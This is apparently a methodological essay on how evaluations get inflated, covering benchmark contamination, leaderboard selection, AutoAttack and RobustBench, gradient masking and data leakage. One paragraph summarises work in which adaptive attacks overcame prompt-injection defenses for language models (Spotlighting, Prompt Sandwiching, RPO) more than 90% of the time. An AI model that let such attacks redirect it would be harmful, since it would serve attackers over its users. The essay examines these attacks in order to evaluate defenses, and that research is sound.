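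A benchmark is contaminated when models have seen its problems in training. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. For each one, a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task, so they had evidently seen those problems in training.

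OpenAI also asked engineers to review 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not reliably solved. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 of the full 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to get much beyond 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which it has since audited too. The best models' scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

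Developers can also inflate a ranking by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare their answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that submitting several entries raises the best score even if the models are identical. This happens because the highest score among ten equally good entries is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their true score.

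Old test sets therefore lasted partly because developers knew what was in the training data and mostly tried variations on similar models. An attack suite might last equally well under similar conditions, so we need to look at what AutoAttack does and which defenses researchers run it on.

### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two of them follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. They start with large steps, and when progress stalls, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far.

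The first gradient attack tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how wrong a classifier is. This can fail for a trivial reason. If someone multiplies all of a classifier's scores by 1,000, its labels stay the same, but its confidence can get so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The second gradient attack therefore uses a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct label, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest of all the scores. The basic version is

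$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this fraction unchanged. The fraction is positive only when the classifier is wrong, so the attack tries to increase it. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is included in case the gradients are useless. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and uses only the model's output, not its gradients.

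Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two of the models were less accurate than the papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. Even so, they recommended AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defenses.

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe its rules, which keep out three kinds of defense:

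- classifiers whose gradients are zero, because gradient attacks can't use them
- classifiers that make random choices, because the same picture may get a different label each time and the gradients become noisy
- classifiers that solve an optimization problem for every picture, because computing a gradient through it is very hard or very expensive

To appear on the RobustBench leaderboard, developers have to publish a paper and share the trained model, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself. The team also accepts results from other attacks, including adaptive ones, partly to keep developers from tailoring their defenses to AutoAttack. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy from any evaluation.

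Xiao and co-workers reported 52.4% accuracy for their defense, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the gradient attacks did, even though it had less information about the model. When the AutoAttack team ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. This case led the team to add a warning, which AutoAttack now prints whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks do.

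### Where fixed attacks failed

AutoAttack succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-100 images against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, while the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on over 85%. Both figures include the 36% of images that the defense misclassified without any attack, so they understate the gap between the two attacks. AutoAttack succeeded on about a quarter of the images that the defense had classified correctly, and the adaptive attack succeeded on nearly four-fifths.

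AutoAttack already included a good enough search method, but someone had to work out how to use it on this defense. Zhang and colleagues, including Croce and Hein, adapted one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks to the defense in the same way as their main attack. The adapted attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%, compared with 61.8% under the complete suite, and further tuning lowered it to 13.8%.

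RobustBench's rules would have excluded this defense because it adds random noise to every picture. The failure therefore involved a kind of defense on which the RobustBench team already distrusted AutoAttack. Zimmermann and colleagues' test for flawed evaluations could also have provided a warning, since the inventors' code passed it only 60% of the time.

It isn't clear that any of this is overfitting. Developers overfit a test by repeatedly choosing whatever scores well on it, and there is no evidence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan did so with AutoAttack. A new defense can score far too high on its first try if the suite is badly suited to its design. A better comparison might be a thermometer that sticks at 40 degrees, which is no use for diagnosing a high fever even if the patient does nothing to fool it.

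Some defenses for language models come closer to real overfitting. Researchers often test language-model defenses on a fixed collection of attack prompts from earlier work. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defenses that change the prompt, the standard attacks of one benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

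A third defense, RPO, uses a protective prompt optimized on known attacks. Two adaptive methods succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks without protecting against others, which is overfitting. They chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques and did not test them all on the same benchmarks, so we can't use their results to estimate how common the problem is or to rank the defenses.

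Adding each new attack to the suite may not help for long. Some researchers have proposed similar "dynamic" benchmarks for ordinary models, in which testers repeatedly collect examples aimed at the latest model and developers train on them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. The proof isn't about defenses, but retraining a defense on each published attack follows much the same cycle.

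### How much error reuse can cause

Statistical theory gives a limit on how far reuse can mislead, provided that developers choose their models without looking at the test scores. Suppose they test $k$ models on $n$ pictures and accept a probability $\delta$ that at least one score is further from the truth than the margin of error. The margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, $2k/\delta$ is 40,000 and its logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 for a million. Mania and colleagues did a more exact calculation for the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's standard test. By their calculation, developers could test 257,397 models with every score within one point of its true value. Taking the models' similarity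 into account raised that number about fourfold.

In practice, developers look at the scores before building the next model. In the worst case, the error can then grow to around $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 32 points for the same numbers. Reaching that error would require combining models in a contrived way, and the studies of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle found no error close to that size.

The gap between AutoAttack's 52% and the adaptive attack's 85% is 33 points. It is tempting to connect this with the 32 points, but the resemblance is a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same kind of test pictures, and a fresh set of pictures would not have closed the gap. To see why, let $A$ now be a defense's accuracy under AutoAttack over all the pictures that could have been in the test. The total error is

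$$\text{score}-\mathrm{RA}=(\text{score}-A)+(A-\mathrm{RA}) .$$

The first difference comes from using a finite number of images, and the formula above bounds it. For 1,000 defenses fixed in advance, it would be at most about 2.3 points. The second difference, $m$, is the share of images on which AutoAttack misses an adversarial example. No such formula bounds it, because attackers choose their attacks after studying the defense.

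(Zhang and colleagues used only 100 pictures, so the margin of error on the gap could be as much as 12 points or so. That still leaves over 20 points that luck can't explain.)

By the same arithmetic, a defense's developers would gain little from the trick from Chatbot Arena. Suppose they trained ten equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 60% under AutoAttack, and published only the best score on 10,000 pictures. One standard deviation is about half a point, so luck would add less than one point to the result. They could gain more if some versions happened to interfere with AutoAttack, because publishing the best score would then select for the second kind of error. This may be the most plausible way for a field to overfit an attack suite unintentionally.

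Hardt's reassurance that rankings hold even when scores fall is also little help here. At 61.8%, Ensemble Everything Everywhere would have been above the 53.4% average that Bunzel reported for CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the same limit, but at 10.9% it would have been far below it. None of the leading classifiers dropped in rank like this on the new ImageNet pictures.

### Models that keep their scores

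Scores under AutoAttack look much more reliable for models with adversarial training. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, the top three CIFAR-10 models scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack. The lowest accuracies anyone had found for them were 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%, at most 0.06 percentage points lower.

But those lowest figures came from the developers' own evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with one other standard attack. A developer who runs one more attack and finds almost nothing new may not have tried very hard. The model that Madry and co-workers published in 2018 provides more convincing evidence, since many researchers have used it to demonstrate new attacks. The best attack on it was only 0.03 points better than the second best, which was only 0.04 points better than the third. Croce and colleagues worried that some attacks had overfitted to this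 model and one other, so that a new attack might do well on them and poorly elsewhere.

They also ran AutoAttack on images from other sources, much as Recht and colleagues had tested ordinary accuracy. Models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were generally more robust on the other images too. The choice of test images therefore seems to matter as little for robust accuracy as for ordinary accuracy, at least for the models that RobustBench accepts.

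These models may keep their scores because adversarial training depends on a gradient attack that works, so the finished model usually has gradients that an attacker can use as well. The best entries were also all variants of this one method, so an attack that is effective on one of them will probably be effective on the rest. Mania and colleagues found a comparable effect in ordinary models, where similarity between models makes a fixed test stay reliable for longer. The similarity also means that the entries could share a weakness that nobody has found.

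Adversarial training is no guarantee either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among the questions on which the literature disagrees. Talluri cites Li and co-workers, who found that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings, and Guo and co-workers, whose attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This is a second-hand account by a single independent researcher, but the TRADES finding deserves attention because RobustBench's three restrictions would not exclude a model trained that way.

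### Re-attacking a random sample

The evidence so far comes from two very different groups of defenses, so it can't be combined into an estimate for defenses in general. The dramatic failures mostly involve unusual designs that someone chose to attack, while the reassuring figures come from leading models that developers tested with standard tools.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, came closest to giving the leaderboard a fresh test. Their program built new suites by adding attacks one at a time, each time choosing the one that fooled the most additional pictures per step of computation. It built one suite for each of two kinds of limit on changes to the picture, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for each. They then ran both suites unchanged on 45 top RobustBench defenses. The suites found a lower accuracy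 than anyone had before for 29 of the defenses, and did at least as well as existing suites on all but one of the 45.

Developers could hardly have tuned their defenses to suites that didn't exist yet, so this resembles the new ImageNet test. The results show that many of the published figures were still too high, although a drop of a few hundredths of a point counts toward the 29 as much as a drop of ten points. But the program chose from the same kinds of attack that AutoAttack uses, and the finished suites were also fixed. If AutoAttack misses a weakness because finding it requires an attack designed for that defense, these suites would probably miss it too.

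A better test would be to draw, say, 20 entries from the leaderboard at random and have experts design an adaptive attack for each, with the same time limit for every entry. Carlini estimates two days per image defense, so one expert would need about 40 working days. If none of the 20 lost more than five points, we could be 95% confident that such an expert would find a loss of that size in fewer than about 14% of all entries. The organizers could add a few models with hidden weaknesses they already know about, without telling the experts, to check that the experts can find them. They would also need a second sample, of defenses that RobustBench's rules exclude, because the rules remove many designs on which AutoAttack is likely to fail.

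The dates of the entries would then help separate the two explanations, as the ages of the classifiers did for Recht and colleagues. If developers have been overfitting to AutoAttack, recent entries should lose more accuracy than those from 2020, because their developers had longer to learn what scores well. If AutoAttack is instead a poor match for certain designs, the losses should depend on the design, and defenses that predate AutoAttack should lose as much as later ones of the same type.

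## Does choosing one's own attack distort results as flexible data analysis does?

Developers who never tune a defense to AutoAttack still decide which other attacks to run on it and when to stop. Psychologists have had similar freedom in their statistical analyses, and it contributed to their field's replication crisis. But trying more attacks pushes the result in the opposite direction from trying more analyses.

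### How flexible analysis produces false findings

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom". Experimenters have to decide when to stop collecting data, which observations to leave out, which measures to combine and what to control for, and they rarely make all of these decisions in advance.

To show how much harm this can do, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment on 20 students. Some listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" and the rest to an instrumental. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the researchers found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that one at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the song had no effect.

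A 5% risk sounds small, but it applies to each test. The chance that at least one of twenty independent tests gives a false positive is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

Analyses of the same data overlap, so they aren't independent. Simmons and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often a flexible researcher would find one anyway:

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
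|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people to each group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

These four ordinary freedoms together do about as much damage as eighteen independent tests.

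Researchers can do this without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues blame both ambiguity and the wish for a significant result. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found that some researchers discarded responses slower than one second, while others kept those of up to three seconds. Each rule was defensible, so a researcher could sincerely prefer the one that gave a significant result.

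*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that a researcher can get misleading results even from a single analysis. For example, a researcher might expect Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The data show the pattern among men but not women, which makes sense if men are more ideological, so the researcher tests the men. If only the women had shown it, the researcher could have tested the women and explained that just as easily. Because the choice of test depended on the data, the false positive rate is no longer held to 5%, even though the researcher ran only one test. Gelman and Loken regretted having called this "fishing", because researchers who know they ran a single test conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

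### The choices in an attack

Someone who attacks a defense has at least as many decisions to make:

- the loss function, which is the quantity that the attack tries to increase
- the step size, the number of steps (iterations) and the number of restarts from new random points
- how to handle any randomness in the defense
- what to substitute for parts that are non-differentiable, meaning that they have no usable gradient
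- which component to attack
- the threat model and the amount of computing to spend

Tramèr and colleagues show how much these choices matter. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Of the thirteen defenses they examined, only three came without an explicit adaptive evaluation, and all thirteen fell anyway. They had picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a random sample, but they published the result for every defense they had picked. These three cases are all on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255:

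| Defense | What was wrong with its developers' attack | Accuracy under that attack | Accuracy under a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | The loss function rewarded fooling detectors that didn't matter | 30% | 11% |
| ME-Net | Each step relied on a single random draw | 35% | 15% |
| Error Correcting Codes | The attack went through a calculation that made gradients unstable | 57% | Under 5% |

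Asymmetrical Adversarial Training had apparently done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to survive their attacks. ME-Net shows how hard it is to know beforehand which choice in an attack will matter. It deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the picture. The original evaluation got around the missing gradient by treating the whole procedure as if it left the picture unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this shortcut was the problem, but a more careful substitute worked slightly worse. Averaging the gradient over 40 random draws helped instead.

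Error Correcting Codes is closer to a case of the self-serving interpretation that Simmons and colleagues describe. It reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture gray. That result should have been a warning, but the paper called the way accuracy fell with increasing ε "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine.

### An attack that stopped too soon

The Ensemble Diversity defense combines several networks and trains them to make different predictions for the wrong labels. Its paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, and its developers had tried many attacks. But three of the main attacks were nearly identical, and each took only ten steps of size ε/10. With so few steps of that size, an attack that starts from the original image can reach the perturbation limit only if it never changes direction.

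Tramèr and colleagues started from the developers' own code and trained model, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the pictures that were left | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

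Nearly half of the reported accuracy disappeared with one change to the attack's step size. An under-tuned attack is the security equivalent of an under-tuned baseline. There was a sign of the problem in the original results, where the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model. This was unlikely, and the paper's main text didn't comment on it.

### An attack of the wrong kind

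Persistence alone would not have exposed k-Winners-Take-All, the defense by Xiao and co-workers on which Square Attack did much better than AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the model's scores jump. The gradient describes the slope between jumps but gives no information about the jumps themselves.

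The developers reported 13.1% accuracy for the plain version and 50.0% for the adversarially trained version. They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy. When Tramèr and colleagues extended the gradient attack to 400 steps, it made no steady progress and seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the picture before each step. After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

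The attack takes two million gradient calculations per picture, compared with at most 40 in the developers' version. How much computing to use is a choice, but a developer with a small budget could have had the right idea and been unable to afford it.

### The same attack in different libraries

Some of these choices are hidden in software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, including the original code where available. They gave every attack the same maximum number of queries to the model. They found five programming errors. They also note that many implementations return the last image the search reached, even if an earlier one was better.

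Their measure of quality, called optimality, uses a curve of the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Let $\rho$ be accuracy without attack, $\epsilon_0$ the size of change at which the best results from all the attacks combined bring accuracy to zero, and $S_a$ the area under the curve for attack $a$ up to $\epsilon_0$. If $S_*$ is the area for the combined results, then

$$\text{optimality of } a=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-S_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-S_*} .$$

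An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known result on every picture, and 0% if it never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$.

APGD, the step-adjusting gradient attack inside AutoAttack, is among the best attacks in the comparison. But Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that on CIFAR-10 it had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They say that such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two defense papers could both truthfully report that they had used APGD and have run tests of very different strength. (Optimality measures closeness to the best attack known, so the 26% can't be converted directly into an error in robust accuracy.)

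### More tests and more attacks

A developer can choose which attacks to run, much as a psychologist can choose which analyses to run, but more testing has the opposite effect. If a psychologist runs $k$ independent tests at the 5% level and reports any success, the chance of a false finding is $1-0.95^k$, which grows with every test. Adding an attack can lower a defense's reported accuracy but can't raise it, provided the developer scores each picture by its worst result over all attacks.

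Suppose that a defense labels 90% of pictures correctly, but every one of those pictures has an adversarial example, and each new attack finds one for 30% of the pictures that earlier attacks missed. Reported accuracy would be 63% after one attack, 15% after five and 0.07% after twenty. Trying twenty analyses would ruin a psychology experiment, but trying twenty attacks here brings the reported accuracy very close to its true value of zero. Real attacks overlap in the adversarial examples they find, and the near copies used on Ensemble Diversity were together little more effective than a single attack.

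The bias in a defense paper therefore comes from stopping the attacks too early. Psychologists can also stop collecting data too early. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher began with ten people in each group, tested after every addition, and stopped at the first significant result or at fifty people, which produced false positives 22% of the time. That researcher should have tested less often, whereas the developers of Ensemble Diversity should have attacked their defense more.

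A defense paper claims the absence of successful attacks, so a closer parallel than flexible data analysis is a small medical trial that reports no side effects. If a drug harms one patient in a hundred, a trial with 50 patients has a 60% chance of seeing no harm. A weak test therefore favors someone who hopes to find nothing, though it usually works against a psychologist who hopes to find an effect.

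Running more attacks cannot raise a defense's reported robustness as long as the developer counts every success. A developer who dismisses a successful attack as unfair, or reports only the last attack, can raise it again.

Randomness in a defense also complicates the comparison. One of the thirteen defenses, a generative classifier, misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time because of its own random draws. At a 5% error rate, someone who submits the same picture twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the same as the chance of at least one false positive in twenty independent significance tests at the 5% level. Whether such a mistake counts as a successful attack or a statistical artifact depends on whether the threat model allows repeated attempts. The question doesn't arise for a defense without randomness, because anyone can rerun the model on the altered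 picture and get the same wrong label.

Revising a defense until a fixed attack fails can inflate results in the same way as flexible data analysis in psychology. Gelman and Loken's point applies here too. If an attack leaves 5% accuracy, the developers will probably change the defense, but if it leaves 48%, they may write up the result. They can then honestly say that they ran the final evaluation only once.

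We can't tell from the thirteen cases how much of the error came from wishful thinking and how much from inexperience with attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the new results, which suggests that the mistakes were honest, but either cause could produce honest mistakes.

### How much honest analysts differ

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026), a SCORE study, gives some idea of how much results vary when analysts have nothing to gain from a particular answer. It examined one claim from each of 100 studies in a stratified random sample of work published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each claim, and other researchers judged whether their statistics were appropriate.

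Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower. Only 34% came within 0.05 of the original result in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20.

Goethe University Frankfurt's *Conclusions Often Diverge When Hundreds of Researchers Reanalyze the Same Data* (2026) reports that 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, and that all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for about a third of the studies. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalyses of a study would have agreed only 22% of the time, so the disagreements were concentrated in certain studies. Observational studies were less robust than experiments.

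The gap between SCORE's 74% and the thirteen failures out of thirteen doesn't show that machine learning is far worse, because SCORE sampled at random and its analysts weren't trying to overturn anything. More importantly, experienced analysts in SCORE were as likely as others to get divergent results, as one would expect if several analyses are equally defensible. But attacking Ensemble Diversity with ten small steps is less defensible than attacking it with 250, because the longer attack found adversarial examples that the shorter one missed, and anyone can check them.

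### Would preregistration help?

Psychologists increasingly preregister their studies, publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. Simmons and colleagues proposed narrower requirements, the first of which is that authors decide in advance when data collection will end.

Preregistration works for a significance test because the 5% error rate holds for any valid test that the researcher fixes beforehand, even an insensitive one. Fixing an attack beforehand does not limit the error in the same way. The attack on Ensemble Diversity, ten steps of ε/10, could have been preregistered and run as planned, and the result could still have been wrong by 48 points.

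Registering a standard attack would be only a little safer. AutoAttack's inventors had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They succeeded by trying an attack, looking at why it failed and changing it, which a strict plan would forbid.

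Even in statistics, not everyone considers a single planned test ideal. Gelman (2018) wrote in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that performing just one preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution.

Developers could sensibly leave the attack open and register the threat model, the test images, the rule that each image keeps its worst result, and a minimum amount of effort. They could also promise to continue until extra steps stop lowering accuracy. On Ensemble Diversity, that promise would have led them to about 10%, since going beyond 250 steps changed nothing. That is much closer than 48% to the 0% that a different attack reached. On k-Winners-Take-All, the promise might not have helped, because the gradient attack had stalled for a reason other than too few steps.

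Full disclosure seems at least as useful. Simmons and colleagues want authors to report every condition they ran, including the failures. Developers could likewise publish every attack they tried, with the result for each picture. Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked other people's defenses, similarly described the attacks that hadn't worked. They suspected that developers had learned too little from earlier papers because those papers showed only the final, successful attack.

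An experiment could separate wishful thinking from lack of skill and also test preregistration. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* describes a design in which several analysts study the same data, each with their own approach. To apply this to attacks, organizers could recruit a few dozen teams that have each built a defense, and ask every team to attack its own defense and another team's, with equal time for both. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have to register a complete attack before accessing the trained model. The others would register only the threat model, the images, the scoring rule and the number of hours. Specialists would then attack all the defenses to provide a common baseline.

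If teams' attacks on their own defenses left accuracy higher than outsiders' attacks did, the likely cause would be wishful thinking. If both groups fell equally far short of the specialists, the cause would be a lack of skill, and rules against flexibility would help little. If teams that preregistered complete attacks found fewer adversarial examples than teams that were free to adapt, preregistering complete attacks would be a mistake. Developers who know that someone will check their work may try harder than usual, so the organizers should also compare each team's result with the accuracy reported in its original paper.

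## Is gradient masking the same kind of error as data leakage and shortcut learning?

The gradient attack on k-Winners-Take-All stalled because that defense makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This is gradient masking, and it accounts for many of the broken defenses. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers often trace inflated scores to data leakage or shortcut learning. In all three cases, a high score comes from something other than the claimed ability. The fault lies in a different place in each case, which affects how to find it and what remains after correcting it.

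### A zero gradient next to an adversarial example

A gradient attack starts from the original picture, $x_0 = x$, and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The sign keeps only the direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. If the gradient is zero, the attack never leaves its starting point.

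Suppose a classifier takes a single number, rounds it to one decimal place, and assigns class 1 if the result is above 0.55. The input 0.56 rounds to 0.6, which is class 1. Inputs of 0.559 and 0.561 also round to 0.6, so the gradient at 0.56 is zero. But 0.54 rounds to 0.5, which is class 0. An attacker who may change the input by 0.02 can therefore reach an adversarial example, but a gradient attack that starts at 0.56 will not find it.

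A classifier without rounding that assigns class 1 to everything above 0.55 gives the same labels as before (except perhaps at 0.55 itself), so the rounding can't have made the classifier more robust and only disabled the attack. Suppose the test inputs are 0.2, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.9. The attacker can flip the labels of the middle two, so robust accuracy is 50% with or without rounding. A gradient attack gives the correct estimate of 50% without rounding, but an estimate of 100% with it.

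An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual to compute the classifier's answer but skipping the rounding when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works because the rounded number is always close to the original.

### Seven of the nine defenses from 2018

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that mask gradients by design, as rounding does. They found three kinds:

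- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some part of the defense is non-differentiable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices. The attacker averages over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, because the defense performs a long chain of calculations. The attacker replaces the chain with something simpler.

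Seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on obfuscated gradients. These were the six that they fully circumvented and Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The table gives one example of each kind, all at roughly ε = 8/255:

| Defense | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
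| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" each picture with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding is similar to the rounding example. It turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a small change usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported 80% accuracy with the developers' own attack, then reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. They attribute this to the training, which taught the model to resist only the developers' weak attack.

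The developers' own results contained a clue. Adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the outsider should never do better. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
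- An attack without access to the model's gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

The rounding classifier shows the fourth sign clearly. A random change of up to 0.02 in either direction moves a value of 0.56 below 0.55 a quarter of the time.

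The problem continued after the warning signs were published. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that the thirteen defenses he had just helped to break had failed in basically the same way as those from 2018. Their developers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that it didn't explain their results, but he concluded that it did in every case. Talluri cites 2025 work by Kassis and co-workers, who found that defenses that clean pictures with a diffusion model also fail once an attacker computes the gradient correctly.

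### Six automatic checks on an attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such warning signs into automated checks. The checks cover how the attack's search progressed as well as its final score.

| What went wrong with the attack | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
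| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture |
| The attack threw away its own success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one |
| The attack stopped too soon | The best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its range over the last ten steps |
| The attack aimed at a simplified copy | The altered picture fools the copy but not the real defense |
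| The search got stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the four most widely used software libraries' versions of the standard gradient attack. A developer could therefore have run the attack as its documentation recommended and still have published a robustness figure that was too high.

They tried the checks mainly on defenses whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 test images for each. Every flawed evaluation triggered at least one check. Correcting the faults reduced accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, an early defense that makes gradients numerically unstable, and from 77% to 1% for a method that detects adversarial examples. Neither an undefended network nor an adversarially trained one triggered any check, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy remained 48%.

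The results for newer models are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on six well-regarded defenses, and each attack failed on at least two of ten pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them. They called these evaluations unreliable. But a failed check shows only that someone could improve the attack, and the improved attack might lower accuracy by forty points or hardly at all. They also warn that passing every check doesn't prove a defense robust, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

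### Data leakage and its eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, studied data leakage in research that uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, and distinguished eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on the data it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling the gaps in both with a single calculation |
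| Selecting features on both sets | Keeping the variables that best predict the test outcomes |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later years and testing on earlier ones |
| Related training and test examples | Data from the same patient in both sets, when the claim is about new patients |
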